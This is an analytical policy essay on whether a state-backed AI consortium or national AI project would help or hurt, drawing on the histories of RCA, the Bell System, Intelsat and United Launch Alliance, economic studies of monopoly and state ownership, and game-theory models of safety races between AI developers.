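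AI also has a physical bottleneck. A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares the computing clusters needed for frontier AI with the plants that enriched uranium. Both are large, expensive and hard to hide, so a state can monitor and control them. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* accepted that data centers costing $100 billion or more would suit a Manhattan-style structure, but doubted that AI would need them. That doubt is much less convincing now that investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year.

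Security gives the government another reason to act. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If so, a company working without the government may be advancing China's AI as well as its own. The Manhattan Project also shows that the government would not need to own the companies. DuPont built the Hanford reactors as a private company, and Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to work for the government in a similar way, through a joint venture.

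### Why it may be a poor model

In 1942 no investor would have funded an atomic bomb, so the government had to. AI developers already have investors and customers. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates the size of an AI version from the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%. That share of today's American economy is about $125 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what companies worldwide are already investing in AI chips and data centers. A government could still speed up AI by combining several developers' compute, but its money would matter much less than it did in 1942.

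The Congressional Research Service identified two other differences when it assessed the Manhattan Project as a model for energy research. The Manhattan Project had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Energy programs had to serve private buyers and pursue several goals that sometimes conflicted, and most observers considered these programs less successful. AI projects would face both problems. Companies want cheap and reliable assistants, the military wants cyber weapons, and safety researchers want systems that people can control. Officials also disagree about what would count as AGI, so a project might have no obvious end point.

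*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues mainly that military importance does not usually lead to a state takeover. Electricity, aerospace and the internet became essential to the armed forces, yet private companies continued to develop them. One commenter replies that those industries, unlike AI, had no bottleneck comparable to uranium enrichment. This is a fair distinction, but it explains why AI would be easier to take over, not why a government would want to do so.

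During the Manhattan Project, the Army fenced off whole towns, censored mail and restricted what each worker could know, but Soviet agents still obtained the bomb's design. Similar measures might stop more thefts than a technology company's security does, but a successful theft of a frontier model would do more damage than the theft of the bomb's design did. The Soviet Union needed four years after the first American test to build its own reactor, make plutonium and test a bomb. A state that stole a model's weights could start using the model within days if it had enough chips to run it.

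## Historical cases of private monopolies and consortia backed by the state

A government can favor one private company or consortium without owning it. The United States did this with telephones from 1913, radio from 1919, satellite communications from 1962 and rocket launches from 2006. In some ways these cases are closer to a government-backed AI consortium than the wartime programs are, because all four began outside the world wars and left much of the work to private companies.

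### RCA and American control of radio

In early 1919 the British Marconi company offered General Electric (GE) just over $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance radio transmitters of the time. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and American naval officers feared that it would control radio too. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts how two of these officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, appealed to the patriotism of GE's directors that April. The directors gave up the sale, although GE had spent over $1 million developing the machine and had no other buyer.

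GE wanted a federal charter that granted it a monopoly. Naval officers helped draft one, but Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who preferred government ownership, would not sign it without consulting Congress and the Cabinet. GE went ahead without a charter, bought out the British owners of Marconi's American subsidiary, and used the business to found the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919.

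RCA never had a legal monopoly, but the government helped it by pushing out its foreign rival, pressing American companies to share patents with it, and supporting it in negotiations abroad. In return, RCA's rules barred foreigners from serving as directors and from voting more than 20% of its stock. A naval officer could also present the government's views at board meetings. Bullard took this role and attended 29 of 32 meetings.

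RCA's market power came mainly from patents. Several companies owned patents on radio technology, but none owned enough to build a complete system. Between 1919 and 1921 GE, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit agreed to license patents to one another and to RCA. The agreements ended the stalemate but also made RCA the only legal seller of the three-element vacuum tube, the key component of new radio equipment. RCA refused to sell tubes to competing communications companies, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. It also refused to exchange licenses with the government, which owned more than 140 radio patents.

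Undersea cables limited what RCA could charge for overseas messages, but buyers of vacuum tubes had no such alternative. RCA was unprepared for the broadcasting boom and could not make enough radio sets. Americans bought 100,000 sets in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. Other manufacturers rushed in, some without knowing that they were infringing patents, and RCA sued them. In the late 1920s, shortwave transmitters built with vacuum tubes replaced the alternator on long-distance routes.

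The Navy objected early. In December 1920 Hooper complained to RCA's chairman, Owen Young, that people inside the company were determined to monopolize radio equipment. A year later Hooper told Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing". The Navy then backed a competitor, Federal Telegraph, which planned a radio link to China. But Federal ran short of money, and in September 1922 it put the project into a joint company in which RCA held 70%.

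RCA's lawsuits angered the public, and Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. RCA began licensing other manufacturers on fairer terms in 1927. The Justice Department sued RCA and its partners in 1930. In a 1932 settlement, GE and Westinghouse gave up their RCA shares, and the companies agreed to make their patent licenses nonexclusive.

### The Bell System

AT&T's group of telephone companies, the Bell System, bought many of its competitors in the early 1900s, until the Justice Department threatened an antitrust suit. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general promising that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying direct competitors without approval. The government let AT&T keep the network it already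 had.

Officials came to accept AT&T's argument that the country needed one connected network that would eventually reach everyone. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them. State commissions set local prices, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw long-distance service.

AT&T's customers did fairly well for decades. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 in 1915 and about $2.50 in 1950, although consumer prices had more than doubled. AT&T's secure revenue also paid for Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947. However, AT&T decided what customers could connect to its network. It banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing a call. The FCC upheld the ban in 1955, and a federal appeals court overturned the FCC's decision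 a year later.

The Pentagon twice opposed Justice Department attempts to break up AT&T. In 1949 the department sued to separate the company from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Pentagon objected because AT&T was doing important weapons work, including running the Sandia nuclear laboratory. A 1956 settlement kept the company whole but confined it to regulated communications and made it license its patents. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked it to drop the case, arguing that national security required a unified network.

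By then AT&T also had competitors. In 1968 the FCC let customers attach other companies' equipment, and in 1969 it let a small company called MCI build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T settled the second suit in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. Long-distance prices then fell, while basic local charges rose because long-distance callers had been subsidizing local service.

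### Comsat and Intelsat

In the early 1960s the US government wanted a worldwide satellite network under American leadership before the Soviet Union could build one. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) says individual companies were unwilling to take the financial risk. AT&T was arguably an exception, since it had put an experimental satellite into orbit in July 1962. But many in Congress did not want it to control the new industry as well.

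In 1962 Congress chartered Comsat, a private corporation with publicly traded shares, to organize a communications satellite network with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat later had the exclusive right to sell the network's capacity in the United States.

The international consortium Intelsat began in 1964. Negotiators used forecasts of telephone traffic to set each member's percentage share of the costs, and each member's votes equaled that percentage. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 votes for Comsat, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and 18.4 divided among the smaller members.

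Comsat could win ordinary votes alone, provided that enough other members attended. For 14 kinds of major decision, such as budgets, satellite designs and large contracts, the supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held:

61 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes

All the other members together had 39 votes, so no major decision could pass without Comsat. But Comsat always needed the support of at least two other members. Britain and France together had enough votes, with 14.5, but France and West Germany, with 12.2, did not. If the members deadlocked for 60 days over certain budgets, contracts or launches, the votes Comsat needed from others fell to 8.5, still slightly more than Britain's 8.4.

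Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total. Their entry would reduce the original shares proportionally, so Comsat's 61% could not fall below 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Comsat kept its majority and also managed the system.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. Its voting article, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, tied each member's votes to its actual use of the satellites, mainly for international traffic, and capped any one governor at 40% of the total. If the board had 21 governors and one country accounted for half of the use, its governor would cast 40% of the votes and the other 20 would split the excess equally, gaining half a percentage point each.

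A major decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. The largest user had 40% of the votes, so it could block the first route alone. To block the second, it needed three allies, because 18 of the 21 governors were enough to pass a decision.

Under this arrangement, Intelsat's yearly charge for half of a two-way telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to under $5,000 in the early 1980s. Better satellites explain much of the fall. Intelsat had no global competitor to compare its prices with, so it is hard to tell whether it could have charged less.

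By then private companies could afford their own satellite systems. According to Hecker (2005), *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, testimony for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), President Reagan determined in 1984 that competing systems were in the national interest, and in 1988 the company PanAmSat began launching satellites for a global network. Undersea fiber-optic cables added more competition.

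The newcomers complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Many of its owners were also state telephone companies that decided which satellites could serve their countries. Some members also wanted change, because an intergovernmental body made business decisions too slowly.

In 2000 Congress passed a law that called for Intelsat to become a private company and made its licenses to serve the United States depend on that change. Intelsat transferred its business to a Bermuda company in July 2001 and gave its members shares in proportion to their investments. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005. The 2000 law also lifted the limits on who could own Comsat, and Lockheed Martin applied to the FCC to take control of Comsat's licenses.

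### United Launch Alliance

In the late 1990s the Pentagon supported two new rocket families, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V, because it expected commercial satellite companies to buy enough launches to sustain both. That demand never came, and in 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed combining their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA).

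Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only two suppliers of medium and heavy launches to the US government, and the FTC concluded that merging their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA) was likely to do significant harm to competition. The Pentagon replied that a single workforce launching more often would make the rockets more reliable, and that this benefit outweighed the harm. The commissioners voted 5–0 for a settlement that let the merger proceed. The settlement required ULA to treat all makers of government satellites equally and its parent companies to consider other launch providers fairly, but it did not restore the lost competition. The Clayton Act has no general exception for national security, but the Pentagon's opinion had much the same effect in this case.

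The Pentagon then paid ULA under two kinds of contract, one for the rockets and the other for overhead such as launch pads, engineering support and salaries. In her GAO testimony, *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle*, Chaplain (2014) credits ULA with contributing to an unparalleled record of successful launches. But she reports that the Pentagon put launch success ahead of cost control until 2010, when officials predicted that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate.

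The GAO (2014) found that the Pentagon had so little data on ULA's costs that it may not have been able to negotiate fair prices. SpaceNews later reported a GAO estimate that the launch program's unit costs had risen 222% over two decades, after adjusting for inflation. That period began before ULA was formed, so ULA was not responsible for the whole increase.

SpaceX, then a small start-up, had sued to stop the merger in 2005. A judge dismissed the case, partly because SpaceX did not yet have a rocket that could compete for the launches. NASA contracts to carry cargo to the International Space Station then helped pay for SpaceX's Falcon 9. In 2011 the Pentagon decided to allow competition and planned to open as many as 14 launches to new suppliers. SpaceX sued again in 2014 over the Air Force's bulk purchase from ULA, was certified in 2015, and got its first contract under the program in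 2016 for about $83 million.

The GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) cites a study that found heavy launches to low Earth orbit became 87% cheaper between 2004 and 2018, with the price per kilogram dropping from $11,600 to $1,500. These are market prices, not what the Pentagon paid, but they suggest how much of a price drop a government would have missed by relying on United Launch Alliance (ULA) alone.

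The Pentagon has since struggled to keep several dependable suppliers. In 2025 it awarded $13.5 billion in launch contracts to three companies (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). In October 2026 the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX because ULA had grounded its new Vulcan rocket (SatNews, 2026, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*). Vulcan failed on a commercial mission the next month. The third supplier, Blue Origin, had lost a rocket in a launchpad explosion in May and had not returned to flight (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*).

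### Whether officials came to protect the companies

Regulatory capture is the tendency of officials to serve the companies they oversee. The economist Alfred Kahn, who later helped dismantle airline regulation, explained in 1971 how this can happen without corruption. A commission responsible for a service has to rely on the existing companies to deliver it, so it gradually comes to identify their interests with the public's. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes Kahn in arguing against government stakes in AI companies.

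The Bell System fits Kahn's account best. The FCC defended AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, and in 1975 it ordered MCI to stop selling a long-distance service that competed with AT&T's ordinary calls. An appeals court overruled it both times. But the FCC had also let MCI into the market, so it did not always protect AT&T. Intelsat's design created a conflict of interest, because many of the bodies that controlled access to national markets also owned shares in the consortium.

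The Navy and the Pentagon behaved differently from Kahn's regulators. The Navy turned against RCA within 14 months of the company's founding. The Pentagon protected ULA for longer, because a failed launch could destroy a satellite worth far more than the rocket, but sought competitors once costs threatened its budget. Both were customers as well as sponsors, and high prices and refusals to sell hurt customers directly. This suggests that a government that mainly buys AI from a favored consortium would turn against it sooner than one that regulates the consortium or owns shares in it, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

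### What ended the privileges

| Arrangement | Began | First serious breach | Privilege ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 1919 | 1922, when the broadcasting boom brought in other manufacturers | 1932, with the antitrust settlement |
| Bell System | 1913 | 1968, when the FCC allowed outside equipment | 1984, with the breakup |
| Intelsat | 1964 | 1984, when Reagan approved competing systems | 2001, with privatization |
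| ULA | 2006 | 2011, when the Pentagon planned for competition | 2015, with SpaceX's certification |

Breaking these monopolies took both outside competitors and government action. MCI needed permission from the FCC and help from the courts, PanAmSat needed Reagan's decision, and SpaceX needed the Air Force to open its launches. The government found it much easier to withdraw a privilege when another company was ready to provide the service. The Navy's attempt to build up Federal Telegraph failed because Federal was too weak to compete.

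The process was also slow, taking between 4 and 17 years from the first serious breach to the end of the privilege. A delay that long might be tolerable for telephones, but frontier AI developers replace their best models within months. A consortium that kept its privilege for even four years after competitors appeared could build a lead that those competitors could not close.

### How far the cases apply to AI

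An AI consortium would resemble RCA if the government encouraged companies to pool their technology to keep it out of foreign hands. The consortium could also deny rivals access to its chips or its best models, much as RCA refused to sell tubes. But radio companies needed one another's patents to build anything complete, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can each train a frontier model alone, so the strongest technical reason for forming RCA does not apply to them. Patents also expire, while an AI developer can keep its methods secret until someone leaks or rediscovers them.

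The Bell System shows that a secure monopoly can pay for excellent research, and an AI consortium might do the same. However, users gain little from sharing an AI model, whereas a telephone is more useful when everyone is on the same network. Regulators would also find it much harder to judge whether a consortium was developing AI safely or quickly enough than to measure the price and quality of a telephone call.

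Intelsat is the closest match for a project shared among countries, and some writers have proposed copying it for AGI. It tied members' votes to their use of the system, which gave the largest member great influence without complete control. In an AI consortium, the same rule would reward the countries that deployed AI fastest, including for military purposes. Intelsat's members also shared a communications service that none of them could use to overpower the others. If one country hosted an AI consortium's data centers and held its model weights, the other members' votes might not stop it from taking over the project.

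ULA is the best guide to how an American merger might win approval, because antitrust officials gave way to the Pentagon's security argument. The economic circumstances were the opposite of AI's, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed ULA after commercial demand for launches had collapsed. ULA also kept two families of rockets so that a fault in one would not ground the other. An AI consortium could maintain two independently trained models for the same reason, but it would lose some of the savings from combining the developers.

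SpaceX could enter the launch market because it had private investors, another government customer and the freedom to build its own rockets. An AI start-up would have the same chance only if it could still buy chips. If the government had assigned most of the country's compute to the consortium, there might be no outsider left to replace it.

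## Statistical studies of monopoly, mergers and state ownership

Long-distance prices fell after the Bell System's breakup, but better equipment might have lowered them anyway. To separate the effect of an event like this from other causes, economists compare the companies or technologies it affected with similar ones it did not. If both groups followed the same trend before the event and diverged afterward, the event probably caused the difference.

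### Opening and breaking up a monopoly

The 1956 settlement that let AT&T avoid being broken up also required it to license 7,820 patents for free, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) tested whether other inventors then built more on these patents by counting how often later patents cited them, compared with similar patents from other owners. Citations from other companies rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies.

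The gain came entirely from outside the telecommunications industry. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones from other manufacturers, so rivals had nobody to sell to and free patents were of little use to them. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reaches the same conclusion. The size of the effect is less certain, since another version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, reports a 7% rise in citations.

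The 1984 breakup increased innovation in Bell's fields, which free patents had not done. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell was active with similar ones in which it was not. Patenting by US inventors rose by 19% more in Bell's fields (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but it produced no fewer high-quality patents, and other companies more than made up the loss. The paper also found a gain of about 15% in oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

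Both breakups separated a bottleneck, such as local telephone lines, from businesses that depended on it. A merger of frontier developers would instead combine direct competitors. The economist Felix Poege studied a closer parallel, the Allies' breakup of I.G. Farben in 1952, and found that patenting rose strongly in the fields where the breakup reduced concentration. All these studies rely on patents, which don't cover inventions that companies keep secret.

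These results bear on Forethought's proposal to make a leading AI developer sell its model weights. Buyers might be able to do little with the weights if the leader also controlled the chips or customers they needed.

### Mergers among defense contractors

In 1993 a Pentagon official invited defense executives to a dinner, later called the "last supper", and urged them to merge because budgets were shrinking. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the idea that the companies needed this encouragement to merge. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7% to 31.3%.

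Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001 to measure what the mergers did. They divided the records into 97 markets, such as guided missiles and medical services. The same merger affected these markets very differently. If two companies have shares *a* and *b*, their merger raises the sum of squared market shares by

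(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Lockheed had 21.6% of the guided missile market and Martin Marietta had 4.9%, so their merger raised the concentration index for that market by about 0.02, where 1 is a monopoly. Lockheed's share of the weapons market was close to zero, so the merger barely changed the index there. Carril and Duggan could therefore compare markets where the mergers removed a serious competitor with markets where they did not.

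An increase of 0.02, the amount a merger of two companies with 10% of the market each would cause, raised the share of money spent without competition or with only one bidder by 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also moved 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, under which the government bears the risk of overruns. As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at the markets most exposed to a planned merger that the companies abandoned after the Justice Department challenged it, and found that competition did not decline.

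The study found no evidence that the mergers raised the government's costs, but its data do not show unit prices or quality. It also compared 194 major weapons programs and estimated that a merger raised a program's total cost by 1% to 2%. The margin of error ranges from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%, so a substantial increase is possible.

Carril and Duggan think the government's power as the main buyer held costs down. Lockheed Martin gets about 70% of its revenue from the US government, but AI developers depend on it far less. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were worth at most $400 million together, while the two companies' annualized revenue reached $105 billion in August 2026. The government might still negotiate a good price from a merged AI developer, but ordinary customers would not have the same bargaining power.

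The estimates also cannot predict the effect of a very large merger. Combining OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would raise the index by about 0.36 if market share is measured by compute. That is 18 times the increase in the example, and multiplying the 7 points by 18 gives 126, which is impossible.

### How much competition is best for innovation

Goldstein and Salib defend an industry of about four frontier firms by arguing that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition. That idea rests on a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Competition and Innovation*. They studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting was highest at moderate levels of competition, forming an upside-down U on a graph. To separate cause from effect, they used policy changes, such as privatizations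 and the European single market, that altered competition for reasons other than the firms' own innovation.

The explanation depends on whether companies are level with their rivals or behind them. Suppose a company that pulls ahead earns $60 million and the company behind it earns nothing. If competition is weak, two level companies might each earn $40 million, so pulling ahead adds only $20 million. If competition is fierce, they might each earn $5 million, so pulling ahead adds $55 million. Catching up, however, gains the company behind $40 million when competition is weak and only $5 million when it is fierce. Competition therefore encourages level companies to innovate and discourages those that have fallen behind. When it becomes very strong, more industries stay divided between a leader and a follower with little reason to catch up, and innovation declines.

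OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level in late 2026, so by this account competition should be strongly encouraging both to innovate. But the study measured profit margins, not the number of companies, so it can't be used to tell whether four developers are better than two. The upside-down U may also not hold everywhere. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies in 2013 and found that innovation declined slightly as competition increased.

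### What state funding did

During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities for research on technologies such as radar and penicillin. It signed 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors and let many of them keep their patents. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compared clusters, each made up of one field of technology in one county. Before 1940, patenting had followed the same trend in clusters that later received more OSRD money and those that received less. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters that had received no OSRD money.

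The gains did not depend on continued government funding or come mainly from the original contractors. New companies appeared, others moved in, and the largest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents tended to fall. So a large government program made local research less concentrated in the long run.

Some of this growth may have displaced growth elsewhere, because inventors and companies could move to the funded clusters. Gross and Sampat partly address this by comparing countries. Patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France, although the war had also damaged those two countries much more. Gross and Sampat doubt that the results apply directly to today's larger and more global research system. OSRD spent about $9 billion in today's money over the whole war, slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure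 in the third quarter of 2026.

### What state ownership did

The best-known review of state and private ownership, William Megginson and Jeffry Netter's *From State to Market* (2001), concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Many of the studies it reviewed compared companies before and after privatization, which can overstate the benefits of privatization if governments sell their most promising companies first. Profit is also an unfair test of a company that the state tells to keep prices low or save jobs.

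In 2006, David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy addressed the selection problem by following nearly all the manufacturers that had begun under state ownership in four countries and adjusting for how well the companies were doing before their sale. Privatization raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, but lowered it by 3% in Russia.

There is less evidence about innovation. Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu found in 2017 that Chinese state-owned companies innovated more after privatization, especially in cities that protected intellectual property well. Nearly all this research is about governments selling companies, and the effects of taking over a successful AI developer might not simply be the opposite.

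### Whether government co-ownership would stifle AI

In June 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that any government ownership, even a small equity stake, would undermine competition and innovation in AI. In his view, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. Companies would spend their effort on pleasing politicians, and newcomers would struggle to enter. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His evidence comes from the history of regulation and from OECD reports on political interference in state-owned companies, and it includes no comparison group.

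Research on privatization supports Thierer's argument when the government controls a company, but it is much weaker evidence against a 5% stake without control. In 1989 Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining compared the largest industrial companies outside the United States and found that those with mixed ownership did substantially worse than private ones, and sometimes earned less than fully state-owned ones. This gives some support to Thierer's view of partial ownership, but the state's holdings in such companies were often large, and a simple comparison cannot rule out that governments had invested in weaker businesses.

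Thierer's best example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant. This shows that officials can interfere in a company without owning most of it, but in this case they used special powers that an ordinary minority stake would not include.

His argument also does not separate state ownership from the loss of competitors. Bell was a private company when it shut out rivals, so private ownership did not prevent the harm he fears. A government could own equal small stakes in every developer and leave them all competing. His case against state ownership also does not extend to state funding, since decades of additional private invention followed OSRD's contracts.

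### Whether pooling would speed it up

Supporters of a national project argue the opposite, that developers would progress faster if they combined their chips and researchers. OSRD's record provides some support for this. It concentrated radar research in a central laboratory at MIT, and Gross and Sampat think its coordination of researchers, manufacturers and soldiers may have mattered as much as its money. But their statistics compare places with more and less funding, not one central laboratory with several competing ones. The studies of Bell and I.G. Farben come closer to making that comparison, and their results favor competition.

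None of these studies measures the advantage of having much more compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI's compute grew three- or fourfold a year, as the two companies' spending has, it would reach that combined level in eight to ten months.

If losing its rivals slowed the combined project by as much as the Bell breakup sped up patenting, the project would move at 84% of its former pace (1/1.19). It would lose about two months of progress a year, which would use up a head start of eight to ten months in four or five years. This is only an illustration, because patents are a poor measure of AI progress and pooling would also remove duplicated work. But it suggests that pooling is more attractive to a government if it expects the race to be short.

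### Likely effects on prices, innovation and access

The effects of monopoly, state funding and state ownership are easier to compare if each is applied to AI separately.

| Arrangement | Prices | Innovation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | Probably higher, unless free models are good substitutes | Probably slower, mainly because outsiders contribute less | The owner can refuse rivals |
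| State funding for several developers | Little direct effect | Probably faster where private money is scarce | Depends on the contracts |
| Small state stakes in several developers | Little direct effect | Uncertain; depends on political interference | More open to political pressure |
| One state-owned developer | Officials could set them below cost | Probably slower than with private competitors | Officials decide who gets it |

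The evidence is strongest on innovation. Falling costs could hide a monopoly's effect on prices. Access matters most to small companies, judging by who benefited from Bell's patents. A state-owned developer could offer small companies cheap access, but it could also reserve its best models for the armed forces.

### If AI automates its own research

In the Bell studies, people outside the monopoly produced the new inventions, and some of them had learned their trade inside it. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley left to start a semiconductor company in California. If AI systems did most of the research, a researcher who left a dominant developer would need a lot of compute, as well as knowledge, to compete with it.

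Bell's inventions also did little to speed up its later ones, whereas a frontier developer can use its models to develop the next ones faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a much larger change than the 19% gain from the Bell breakup. If a bigger project sped itself up more, the gains from pooling could outweigh the loss of competition. If self-improvement instead required many different approaches, losing competitors would do more harm than it did in telephones.

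The timescales also differ. The gains from opening Bell's patents appeared over five years and those from wartime research over 25, by which time an AI leader's advantage might be permanent. The theory behind the upside-down U assumes that whenever a leader advances, its follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step. A developer that kept its methods secret while its AI improved itself could get many steps ahead, a case the theory doesn't cover.

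## Game theory on whether fewer developers would be safer

Competition between developers can speed up innovation, but it can also tempt them to spend less time on safety. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when developers would do so and whether merging them would prevent it.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers are racing to build AGI. Careful work carries a 5% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and fast work carries a 20% risk. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Developers working at the same pace have equal chances, but one that works fast always beats one that works carefully. Only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. Each developer's average payoff is then:

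| Developer's own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.475 (½ × 0.95) | 0 |
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.40 (½ × 0.80) |

A developer does better by working fast whether its rival is careful (0.80 rather than 0.475) or fast (0.40 rather than 0). So both work fast and get 0.40 each, although they would have got 0.475 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The race also quadruples the risk to everyone else.

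With no rival to beat, a merged project gets a payoff of 0.95 from careful work and 0.80 from fast work, so it works carefully. A rule requiring both developers to work carefully would make the world just as safe without a merger, if someone could enforce it.

If there is also a foreign project as capable as the merged one, the merged project faces the same table as before, with the foreign project as its rival. It therefore works fast, and the risk returns to 20% even though the merger has reduced the number of racers from three to two.

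Merging developers could still help in two ways. First, if careful work takes six months longer and pooling puts the merged project nine months ahead, the project can be careful and still win. Second, a deal with the foreign rival would be slightly easier to keep, because each of three equal racers gets only 0.32 if all are careful (0.95 ÷ 3) and so has more to gain by cheating than each of two racers would.

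These results depend heavily on treating a disaster as no worse than losing. If a disaster counts as −4, two careful developers get 0.275 each on average, while a fast developer facing a careful one gets 0 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4). Each would then rather be careful, as long as it expects the other to be careful too. With these risks, that preference for care begins when a disaster is about 2.2 times as bad as winning is good. If a disaster still counts as 0, it begins when the risk of fast work exceeds 52.5%.

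The game is then a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A developer that expects the other to race still does best to race too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to the choice between building superintelligence and not building it at all. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, an agreement not to build is stable once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad.

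### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The best-known model of an AI race lets developers choose any level of safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe it with five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When it is low, cutting corners on safety can easily decide the race.
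- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

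In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as capability becomes more important. The formulas for all three information cases give these risks when µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

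| Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity helps a lot. If three teams know only their own capabilities, halving *e* cuts the risk from 50% to 25%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information increases the risk. When every team knows where it stands, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk. In 2013 researchers knew so little about how hard AI was that the no-information case seemed realistic. Today's developers can compare their models on dozens of benchmarks, so the last column fits their situation better.

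The results have two exceptions. First, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. Second, public information can be safer than private information when µ and *e* are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information.

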